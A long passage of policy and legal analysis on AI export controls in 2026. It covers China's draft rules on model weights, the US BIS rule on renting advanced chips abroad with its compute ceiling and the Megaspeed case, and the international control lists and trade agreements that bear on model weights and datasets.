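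The exception would not help a model that also met one of the tests for core technology, so Moonshot would gain nothing by showing that K3 was trained on no important data. The Straits Times describes the data and size tests as a single condition, under which a model would have to meet both. Both law firms treat them as separate, which is more likely to be right, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal explicitly warns that the data exception does not override the other tests.

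### The proposed bans on attack tools

Three of the proposed export bans concern harmful or sensitive uses more directly. One would cover AI technology that writes malicious code, adapts it to get past defences or automatically produces versions that security software misses. It would apply only if the technology reaches specified performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another would cover high-performance AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, if they are designed mainly for use in such systems. The third would cover certain biomedical techniques for giving pathogens new functions.

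Technology for finding software flaws, which defenders also use, would need only a licence if it met certain benchmarks. The draft takes account of what a system is for, but that is easier to judge for a specialised hacking program than for a general-purpose model. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had published for general use, to produce working Firefox attacks. The developer of a model like that could probably publish it with automatic approval if officials classed it as a tool for finding flaws, but could not export it if they classed it as banned attack technology.

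Developers therefore have a reason to weaken a model's hacking ability before publishing it, as some in China have begun to do. Hosting a model instead of publishing it may not avoid a ban. The ministry has promised that foreigners may use restricted models through hosted services, but it did not mention prohibited technology in that promise.

### One model, four ways abroad

Suppose a company in Chengdu has trained a model with 2.5 trillion weights, and a bank in São Paulo wants to use it. The company used no core or important data, the model meets none of the tests for banned technology, and nobody outside the company has a copy. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's answers to reporters, which show how the draft would treat each way of supplying the bank.

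A company can keep its model in China and let a foreign bank send questions to it. The ministry asks whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. Here it does not, because the bank receives only answers, so the controls on large models do not cover use through an app, a website, a programming interface or an online software service. If the company also sends the bank unpublished technical documents to help it connect, those may need a separate licence.

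The bank may prefer to run a private copy so that its customers' records stay in Brazil. Because the bank would gain the ability to run the model independently, the company would need a licence to deliver the weights, even if it kept all its intellectual property and forbade the bank to share the files.

The company could also copy the weights to its own cloud in Brazil and let the bank query them there. Copying the weights is an export even though the company keeps control of them, but the ministry says it could qualify for automatic approval because the risk is fairly easy to control. It is less clear whether the company would qualify if it rented servers from someone else. Automatic approval is even less likely if the company gives the model to an American cloud company to sell, as Z.ai has done with some of its products on Amazon's cloud, because Amazon's machines are not the developer's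 "own cloud" in the ordinary sense.

Finally, the company can publish the weights. The ministry would approve this automatically too, so the export could go ahead almost as soon as the company reported it. The weights would then be public and outside the controls, and the bank could download them without involving the company.

| Route to the bank | Under the draft | Registration since 16 October 2026 |
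|---|---|---|
| Hosted in China | Outside the controls on large models | Probably not needed, since no technology leaves China |
| Private copy of the weights | Licence needed | Needed |
| The company's own cloud in Brazil | An export, with automatic approval | Probably needed if a foreign subsidiary gets the right to use the model |
| Open release | Automatic approval for the release; public weights are then outside the controls | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered first |

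The ministry would also exclude lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device, such as a phone. It has not defined "lightweight", and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to assume that calling something an on-device model is enough to exclude it.

The draft is strictest about the private copy, which goes to one identified bank, yet the company could release the same weights to the whole world with automatic approval. The American control of January 2025 had the same oddity. Under the Chinese draft, however, officials would learn of a release before it happened. How much that matters depends on whether approval is automatic in practice, and Akin notes that the ministry has not published all the details. If officials can delay an application while they ask about a model's abilities, they will have a power over open release that American officials lack.

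The draft treats hosted models in almost the opposite way to Lutnick's order to Anthropic four months earlier. It also differs from China's rules on data, which count a foreigner's query to a database in Shanghai as an export. A Chinese developer that wants to avoid export paperwork would do best to keep its weights in China and sell access, which the Chinese government could order it to cut off.

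### The incentive to publish early

The draft does not restrict exports of AI technology already in the public domain, for example through an open release or an academic paper. Moonshot published K3's weights in July, so anyone in China may send a copy abroad. K3's unpublished training code remains covered. On a plain reading, the draft would also cover a private version fine-tuned by a Chinese company, because the altered weights are not public and still number 2.8 trillion. The draft appears to have no counterpart to the American allowance for modest fine-tuning of published models.

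According to ChinaTalk, the draft rules give developers a reason to release their largest models before the rules become final. A developer gains little by rushing if open releases will get automatic approval as promised, but it has more reason to hurry if it doubts that promise or fears that officials might class its model as banned attack technology. A company trying to beat a deadline might also skip the kind of delay that Z.ai allowed for safety work on GLM-5.3.

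*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) discusses Indian companies that build on DeepSeek and Qwen models. These companies can keep the models they have downloaded, but they don't know whether they will be able to download the next version's weights, or on what terms.

### The reversed sale of Manus

The registration duty also applies when a foreign company gains control of technology in China, even if nobody transfers any files. ChinaTalk traces this rule to Manus, a Chinese start-up that developed AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and the Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal. A security review headed by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, then led to the deal's reversal.

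Officials had relied on their power to review investments. If the draft becomes final, they could treat a sale like this as a technology export and require a licence. In ChinaTalk's view, moving the headquarters to Singapore first would not help. Moving listed weights or source code out of China would ordinarily have been an export too, so the company would have needed permission for that, even though it might argue after the move that it had no technology left "in China", as the draft words it, to control.

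Chinese officials are also thinking about other such relocations. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, blames American limits on investment in China for some funds' demands that Chinese companies relocate. It describes a leading AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its staff and technology to the United States.

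### What Beijing wants from the rules

The Commerce Ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country. It gave safety as one of its main reasons, warning that armed groups or other malicious users could use AI-written malware to attack sensitive systems. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, thought the revision was "more than routine maintenance" and a signal that China would protect industries in which it has a growing lead.

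Some commentators see the draft as retaliation for American controls on AI chips, and a Taiwanese newspaper report, 聯合新聞網's *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, presents it that way. The timing only weakly supports this reading. The ministry was already consulting AI and chip companies in July, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), and it published the draft while the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety. The draft would also do little harm to American users, who could still query Chinese models and download new ones.

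Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that Beijing wanted to regulate access to Chinese technology more closely, partly in response to Western countries' own sovereignty requirements (Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). ChinaTalk sees the controls on large models, chip design and computing clusters mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. It adds that Xi Jinping does not separate this aim from national security, and quotes a 2020 speech in which he said one depends on the other.

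Protecting Chinese technology seems the best explanation for most of the draft. It accounts for the licences on private copies, the freedom to sell hosted access and the attention to foreign takeovers. It also fits the lenient treatment of open releases, because these have won Chinese developers users and trust around the world and usually leave out the training code and data that a competitor would want for building the next model.

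Safety concerns explain the bans on attack tools and pathogen techniques, but not the treatment of large models. Officials worried mainly about a criminal group misusing a model with two trillion weights would have more reason to fear an open release than a licensed copy in a Brazilian bank. Officials may intend to use registration to spot dangerous releases, but the ministry has not said it will test models before approving them.

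The rules could also serve foreign policy. The ministry promised members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted, easier exports for training, technology sharing and joint work on rules. Once a licence requirement exists, officials can relax it for friendly countries and tighten it for others without changing the list of technologies.

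## 2022–2026: renting controlled chips through foreign data centres

Chinese developers have trained models on American chips that they could not lawfully buy. BIS has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre, and no American rule clearly prohibited this until November 2026.

### Why the controls stopped a sale but not a rental

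The 2022 controls let Chinese companies buy the chips through subsidiaries in many other countries. From 17 November 2023, BIS therefore also required a licence for chips intended for a "covered company", wherever it was located. A covered company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of 22 countries under an American arms embargo. The list includes Russia, Iran, North Korea, Haiti, Iraq and Lebanon, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

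Suppose a Malaysian firm bought a thousand Nvidia chips in 2024 for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur and rented them to a developer in Beijing. Exporting the chips to a Malaysian buyer in Malaysia did not require a licence. The developer never received the chips, and under BIS's 2009 letter, supplying computing power did not count as an export.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The developer could also take its finished weights home, because BIS never enforced a control on them.

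### Attempts to identify the customers, 2024 to mid-2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would have recorded customers' names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses, and reported foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have finalized the proposal. It would not have covered the Malaysian firm, which rented out its own chips rather than reselling an American service.

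According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned chip sellers to treat it as a "red flag" if a cloud provider would use their chips to train models for Chinese companies. BIS's concern was that the models might serve a weapons programme or military intelligence. Sellers had to ask more questions, but the warning did not require a licence for ordinary commercial training.

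In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips in China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. As conditions on remote use, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the buyer to screen its own customers and the applicant to list any remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are based there. BIS kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' purchases outside China. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai but probably not in Malaysia, though it could rent them from a Malaysian firm without applying.

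BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that exporters still needed licences to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Exporters had asked because the Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 requirement to another section of the EAR, and BIS had then stopped enforcing the rule. BIS did not mention customers who only rented chips, and it told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice.

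The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, would address rental directly by letting BIS control remote access as it controls exports. In outline, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under American jurisdiction through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service, from somewhere other than where the item is. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed it on 18 November. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

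### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released a rule without waiting for the Senate. Unusually, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale took this statement as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

It controls the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. The ceiling applies to the combined access of all covered companies at one data centre, or across several that operate as a single linked system.

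To show that it lacks such knowledge, a seller must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller must also warn the buyer that a later change of use may need a licence.

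The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers these countries likely places for diversion. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt in the five countries if the supplier reports monthly on the chips, their quantity and the companies involved.

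| Transaction after 19 November 2026 | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A seller ships chips to a data centre in Norway that it knows will exceed the ceiling for Chinese companies | Yes |
| A Malaysian company imports chips to serve only Malaysian banks | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American company imports the same chips into Malaysia to serve the same banks | No, if the supplier files monthly reports |
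| The American company later gives Chinese companies access above the ceiling | Yes; its nationality does not exempt it |
| Chinese retailers use part of a large Norwegian data centre only to rank products for shoppers | No, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS |
| A Chinese company rents chips in Virginia | No; the chips have not left the United States |

The retailers fall under an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or content. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, so a retailer that added a chatbot would lose it.

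Data centres that already served covered companies above the ceiling have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centres continuing without one may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

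In the same document, BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on model weights and its limits on how many chips most countries could import. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the department delayed a replacement.

### Was renting already illegal?

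BIS also claimed that some rentals had needed a licence since 2023. The earlier rule covered chips "for" a covered company. BIS now says that "for" always included chips exported on behalf of a company that was a data centre's main remote user, with more than half of its computing power. This test appears to have no minimum size. If a Chinese company uses 60 of the 100 chips in a small data centre, BIS's reading covers the export of those chips even though they are far below the new ceiling. BIS told companies to report themselves if they had broken the requirement.

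The word "for" can be read that way, but little in BIS's earlier conduct suggested that reading. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley concludes that export controls did not bar this kind of rental before November. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, and its May 2026 guidance restated the 2023 requirement without mentioning remote users. American courts are reluctant to punish a company under a rule whose meaning it could not reasonably have known, so BIS would probably struggle to penalise past rentals on this ground alone.

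The new ceiling has a firmer legal basis, at least for chips not yet shipped, because BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use the goods. It is harder to justify for chips already in Malaysia, which do not move when a Chinese customer logs in. But the EAR define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so BIS has a better argument than it had in June, when the Commerce Department treated questions to Anthropic's models as exports. WilmerHale still doubts that Congress has authorised every part of the rule.

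### What a developer can train under the ceiling

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's B200 can perform about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. A data centre can therefore let covered companies use 333 B200s without exceeding a total TPP of 12 million. The same ceiling allows 757 of the older H100s.

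The time needed to train a model is:

training time = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

If training achieves 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed (their utilisation), which is reasonable for a well-run job, 333 B200s perform 333 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 3 × 10^17, operations per second. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations, about the size of the largest Chinese runs before late October 2026, would take 6.7 × 10^7 seconds, or a little over two years. Chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer that could use 8-bit numbers throughout, at the same utilisation, would roughly halve the time.

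| Training run | Operations | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, the genome model | 2.2 × 10^24 | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| DeepSeek V3, the basis of R1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months | 2 months |
| The largest Chinese runs | 2 × 10^25 | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| The threshold in China's draft rules | 10^26 | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

A model that took two years to train would probably be obsolete when finished, because in 2026 tests the best open models were only about four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The ceiling is therefore low enough to prevent a developer from training a large, competitive model at one data centre. But it limits only how many chips customers can use at once, so a developer willing to wait could still train a model the size of V3. It hardly restricts the training of specialised biological models, which are often much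 smaller than Evo 2.

### Splitting the work

A Chinese developer could not avoid the ceiling by opening several accounts at one data centre, because the accounts are counted together. Forty Chinese start-ups that each rented ten B200s in the same building would also exceed the ceiling, with 400 chips between them, though none of them could train a large model quickly.

Renting from several operators is more promising. With 333 B200s in each of ten data centres, a developer could in theory complete the run of 2 × 10^25 operations in 77 days. The machines would have to exchange results constantly, and slow connections between distant sites would leave them idle some of the time. Connecting the sites into one system could also make them "linked data centres", whose totals count together, because the rule covers digital links as well as physical ones.

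Splitting work among data centre operators may be hard to detect. Each seller has to ask only about the data centre it supplies, so ten unrelated operators could each truthfully report a customer below the ceiling. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers might divide their training among providers in this way. Some work, such as small experiments and generating training data for another model, needs little connection between sites, so a developer could spread it across several data centres without linking them.

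A developer might also use another company to conceal its involvement. BIS requires data centres to look at indirect ownership and control partly to stop companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs. The rule also covers customers with no Chinese owner if they train or supply models for covered companies, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A Singaporean start-up that secretly trains a model for a company in Shenzhen would therefore be covered if the data centre found out. The data centre can check a company register, but it may not learn whom the start-up is working for.

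### Megaspeed

The best-known company in this business is Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, has facilities in Malaysia and supplies computing power to Chinese companies. The US Commerce and Justice departments described part of its history in a joint statement on the day BIS released the rule. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Commerce began investigating possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with Singapore's police and interviewed Alice Huang, who ran it at the time. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation.

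Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. Megaspeed told news organisations that its business was lawful and that it had hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation (NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026)). The American departments promised to act on any crime that "may have occurred". Tom's Hardware has since reported that the United States blacklisted the company.

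The reported sums also differ. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, while a headline in The Information refers to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. Neither figure shows how many chips, if any, physically reached China.

Smuggling chips into China was already illegal before November, and a company that lies on customs forms may also lie to its supplier about its customers. The new ceiling would have mattered more to Megaspeed's rental business, which may have been legal when it began. If prosecutors adopt BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, they could also treat some of those rentals as violations, and a court might then have to interpret the word "for" in the rule.

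### Privacy, cost and foreign governments' objections

The duty to identify customers extends beyond China. The operator of a data centre in Frankfurt has to ask all its customers who owns them to find out which have Chinese owners, and it may have to show its supplier how it checked. The supplier may also sell to the operator's competitors, so operators have reason to worry about confidential business information. If the records name individual owners, sending those records to an American supplier would also require a legal basis under the GDPR. The 2024 proposal was more intrusive in one respect, because it covered even foreign customers who rented a single machine. The November rule concerns companies and applies only to data centres that use advanced AI chips.

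Large cloud companies already have compliance departments, but a small operator may have to set one up or turn away Chinese customers. Many operators will probably turn them away even when the customer's use would be lawful, because a mistake could cut off the operator's supply of chips. In Malaysia, these operators also compete with American-owned data centres that don't need licences for the chips they use to serve local customers.

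Foreign governments may object that Washington is deciding who can use data centres on their soil. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Malaysia or Brazil could make the same complaint without sharing Beijing's obvious interest in the matter. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, and that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. A scheme like Malaysia's could give the United States some of the information it wants while leaving the decisions to local officials.

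American chip companies worry more about losing customers to foreign competitors. In 2025 their trade association objected that the Diffusion Rule's limits would push buyers towards non-American chips, even inferior ones (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). The November rule gives Chinese developers a similar reason to buy from Huawei. Huawei's chips do not seem to be a full substitute yet, since observers expect the rule to delay Z.ai's and Moonshot's next models by months. But the money developers would have spent on rentals could help pay for better Chinese chips, so the rule's effect is likely to weaken over time.

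Chinese developers might also move their work to data centres in the United States, which the rule does not cover. American officials could more easily investigate an operator there, but without something like the 2024 proposal, no general rule requires the operator to identify its foreign customers.

### Running a model that is already public

The ceiling applies to both training and running a model, but running one takes far less computing power. Kimi K3 is too large for one server with eight H200 chips but fits across two. Those 16 chips have a combined TPP of about 253,000, roughly 2 per cent of the ceiling. Chinese companies could therefore run 47 copies of K3 at one foreign data centre without triggering the ceiling's licence requirement, and each copy could serve many users.

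Most people who might misuse K3 are outside the rule. If a ransomware gang in Europe rents two servers to run it, the data centre has to check whether the gang has owners in a covered country, but not which model it runs or why. But a data centre might need a licence to rent 400 B200s to a Singaporean company that supplies K3 to Chinese businesses, even though those businesses could lawfully download the same weights and run them in China.

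The operator can shut down the gang's servers after a complaint, as it could before November, but the gang can then move its copy of K3 to another data centre.

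## 1996–2026: what international agreements cover

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each write their own export rules, but much of what they control comes from lists they agreed with other governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps the broadest list, covering conventional arms and "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civil and military uses. The Australia Group keeps a similar list for chemical and biological weapons.

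### How an agreed list becomes law

Wassenaar replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee of Western allies that kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, CoCom's 17 members began planning a successor in November 1993, when governments also wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. Russia joined the new body, and the participants adopted its founding text in July 1996.

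Each group's members, in both Wassenaar and the Australia Group, agree on a list by consensus, and each government then puts it into national law. Neither group can license an export or punish an exporter. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) leave the decision to allow a transfer to the government's "sole and sovereign judgment".

The Australia Group has a "no undercut" policy. If Japan refuses to license a fermenter for a particular laboratory, Australia must consult Japan before licensing a similar one for the same laboratory, but may then go ahead. The policy defines similar exports in terms of biological agents, chemicals and equipment, so it may not apply to a dataset or a model. Countries outside the group can adopt its guidelines on their own, as Kazakhstan did in 2015, according to the WTO's *International export regulations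 and controls*.

### Published weights and a pathogen dataset

Both bodies exempt open material. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) does not control technology "in the public domain" or "basic scientific research". The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) defines the public domain as anything made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", much like the American rule on published material. Copyrighted material can still qualify. Basic research means work done mainly to learn "fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts", not primarily for a practical purpose.

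Neither of the Wassenaar Arrangement's two control lists has an entry for the weights of a general-purpose model. If members added one, Kimi K3 would probably still be exempt, because anyone who downloads it may pass it on. The first LLaMA would not have been exempt in 2023, when Meta gave it only to approved researchers.

A few existing control-list entries come close to covering AI. Since 2013 Wassenaar has controlled software specially designed to create or deliver "intrusion software", which secretly gets past a computer's defences. A purpose-built hacking agent might fit that description, but a general model that is good at hacking probably would not. The Australia Group controls software designed for certain DNA synthesisers if the software can design and build working genetic elements from sequence data. Evo 2, the genome model, was not designed for such a machine, and its weights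 are already public.

A dataset is harder to classify. Suppose a university measures which mutations help a bird flu virus spread between mammals. The Australia Group controls technology "directly associated" with listed pathogens, as far as national law permits. The measurements are exempt as public domain information if the university has already posted them for everyone. If access is controlled, they lose that exemption, as they would under the American rules, and the university must rely on the exemption for basic research.

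A similar case arose in the Netherlands after Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 the Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to send his paper to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and got one. In 2013 a Dutch court read both exemptions narrowly and held that the government had been right to require the licence. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the licence was required.

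The dispute exposed a gap in the exemption's wording. It covers information that someone has already made available, so it may not help a scientist who is about to publish for the first time. The American rules avoid this problem by allowing authors to send unpublished manuscripts and datasets to foreign journals. A European government that wanted to review a dangerous dataset before release could try the Dutch argument, but only if an existing entry covered the data. No entry covers ordinary model weights, so the government could not use the argument for them.

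### Russia's veto and China's absence

Any one of the Wassenaar Arrangement's 42 members can block an addition to its control lists. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, Russia has vetoed several additions, and a growing number of states and the EU have since adopted controls that members had discussed within the Arrangement.

In 2025 the EU created a separate series of entries for this purpose, including entries for quantum computers and very powerful chips. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes an expansion that took effect on 20 November 2026, mainly covering chipmaking equipment and chips for data centres. The EU could add model weights the same way if its member states first agreed to control them.

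WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that some American and European officials have discussed going further, with a "Wassenaar minus one" that excludes Russia. The existing arrangement still works on less contentious items. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists changes to entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, but does not mention AI. The members meet again in December 2026.

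China belongs to neither body, so it cannot veto a new entry, but it has not committed to follow one either. Even if Wassenaar's members unanimously agreed to an entry for model weights, Moonshot and Z.ai could still publish theirs, subject to China's own draft controls. In November 2026, BIS named five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, as likely places for chip diversion. None of the five belongs to Wassenaar.

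The United States has begun to build a different coalition. In mid-November it and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes it as a shared framework for protecting AI supply chains. The signatories include Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, none of which belongs to Wassenaar. They promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, including software and knowledge. That could help if someone stole a closed model's weights, but it does not address developers who publish their own weights.

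Biology may offer an easier route to agreement because Russia is not in the Australia Group and so cannot veto its decisions. The group's members could add an entry for specialised biological models or for the most dangerous pathogen data. They would still have to decide whether to keep the public-domain exemption. If they kept it, the entry would cover private transfers but not open release.

### Could open release breach Resolution 1540?

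Unlike the two lists, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, including China and Russia. The Council adopted it in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from "non-State actors", such as terrorist groups. States must not support non-State actors that try to get these weapons, and must make it a crime for them to make or acquire the weapons or for others to help. States must also maintain effective controls, including export controls, over "related materials".

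The resolution defines those materials to include equipment and technology. The technology must be usable for making or delivering such weapons, and it must either be covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or appear on a national control list. The resolution doesn't cover hacking tools unless they contribute to one of these weapons.

A government is not in breach just because a private company publishes a general-purpose model. The company is not the state, and publishing a file for everyone is different from knowingly supporting a group that wants a weapon. The duty to control related materials also does little to restrict publication, because no international list covers model weights and the lists exempt public material.

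The argument would be stronger if a government paid for a model, learned from its own tests that the model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, and then published the weights or allowed their release. Other states could say that its controls were not "effective", a word Resolution 1540 leaves undefined. The committee that oversees the resolution reviews states' reports and arranges assistance, but it cannot order a file taken down. The resolution is therefore more useful to governments as a reason to pass laws on dangerous biological models than as a way to challenge each other's releases.

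### Uploading a controlled file to a foreign server

Under the EU's dual-use regulation, adopted in 2021, sending listed software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU is an export, and so is making it available electronically to people there. A Dutch company can therefore export a controlled drawing by letting an engineer in Brazil open it on a server in Amsterdam.

The regulation has no counterpart to the American exception for end-to-end encryption. If the Dutch company encrypts the drawing, keeps the only key and stores the file in Virginia, this still appears to be an export under the regulation's plain wording, because the file has gone to a destination outside the EU. National authorities issue the licences and interpret the rule, so the company would have to ask the Dutch authority.

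British law uses similar wording because the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) is still based on the EU's earlier regulation of 2009. Under the government's guidance on cloud storage, however, the intended recipient's location matters more than the server's. A company in Manchester that stores a well-protected file in Virginia for its own British staff is therefore in a better position than the Dutch company. A company in Belfast has to consider the EU's 2021 regulation, because it applies in Northern Ireland.

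These differences matter when a company trains or prompts a model with controlled technical data. They hardly matter yet for model weights, because neither the EU nor the UK has weights on its control list.

### A firm that cannot obey both sides

According to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025), the United States bases its claims over foreign-made items on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress deliberately drafted broadly with Chinese competition in mind. In October 2025, China made a similar claim over foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, but suspended it the next month.

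The EU tries to protect its companies from some of these claims with a 1996 blocking statute. It forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, allows them to recover damages, and lets the Commission exempt companies that would otherwise suffer serious harm. The annex, expanded in 2018, lists American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran but not the EAR, so the statute would not have forbidden a European cloud company to comply with the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

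Telekom Deutschland's dispute with Bank Melli, an Iranian bank, shows how the statute works for an online service. The company cancelled the bank's telephone and internet contracts in 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions. About half of the Telekom group's turnover came from the United States. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that a company may normally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a blocked law, it must prove that it had another reason. The national court must also consider whether forcing the company to continue would cause it disproportionate losses. A German company that hosted an AI model for the bank would face the same test.

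China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to carry out foreign "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese companies, and lets the victims sue. Suppose an operator in Frankfurt rents 400 Nvidia B200 chips to a company in Shenzhen and also owns a business in Shanghai. Its American supplier cannot ship more chips without a licence while the Shenzhen company's use stays above the November ceiling, so the operator may lose its supply unless it cuts the customer back to 300 chips. If it does so, the customer might sue it in China, where the Shanghai business has assets a court could seize.

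European law does not protect the operator, because the blocking statute does not cover the American chip rule. The operator could write the ceiling into its contracts from the start, which would at least give it a commercial ground for refusing extra chips, though a Chinese court might not accept it. In practice, companies tend to obey whichever government can hurt them more, which for a data centre full of Nvidia chips is usually the United States.

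### Trade agreements and their security exceptions

Several recent trade agreements protect the movement of data. The agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars governments from restricting cross-border transfers of information for business, unless a restriction serves a legitimate public purpose and goes no further than necessary. It also forbids them to require a company to use local servers as a condition of doing business.

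On its face, the June order restricted this kind of transfer when it stopped a lawyer in Ottawa from sending questions to Fable 5. But the same agreement lets each government take measures that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. Canada could argue that the United States had invoked the exception in bad faith, but would otherwise struggle to challenge the order.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on services offers a foreign customer even less, since it mainly protects companies that want to sell in another country. If the United States banned Moonshot's hosted service, the agreement would be more useful to Moonshot than to its customers, because the WTO's appeal judges held in a 2005 dispute over online gambling that a complete ban on remote supply can break a promise to open a market.

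The United States would again rely on a security exception. The WTO's exception is narrower, because the most relevant part applies in "time of war or other emergency in international relations". In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian transit, a panel ruled that WTO judges may check whether such an emergency exists. The United States rejects this view. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022. However, the appeal body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so a losing government can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

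Data-localisation rules are easier to challenge when a government adopts them to favour local companies, but much still depends on the agreement. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China, Japan and Australia, has a clause on data flows but bars members from disputing each other's security measures under it. China can therefore defend most of its limits on "important data" as security measures. The EU's proposed sovereignty levels apply to public bodies' purchases, which the main WTO rules on services exempt. American cloud companies might have a better case under the WTO's separate agreement on government procurement, though it has its own security exception.

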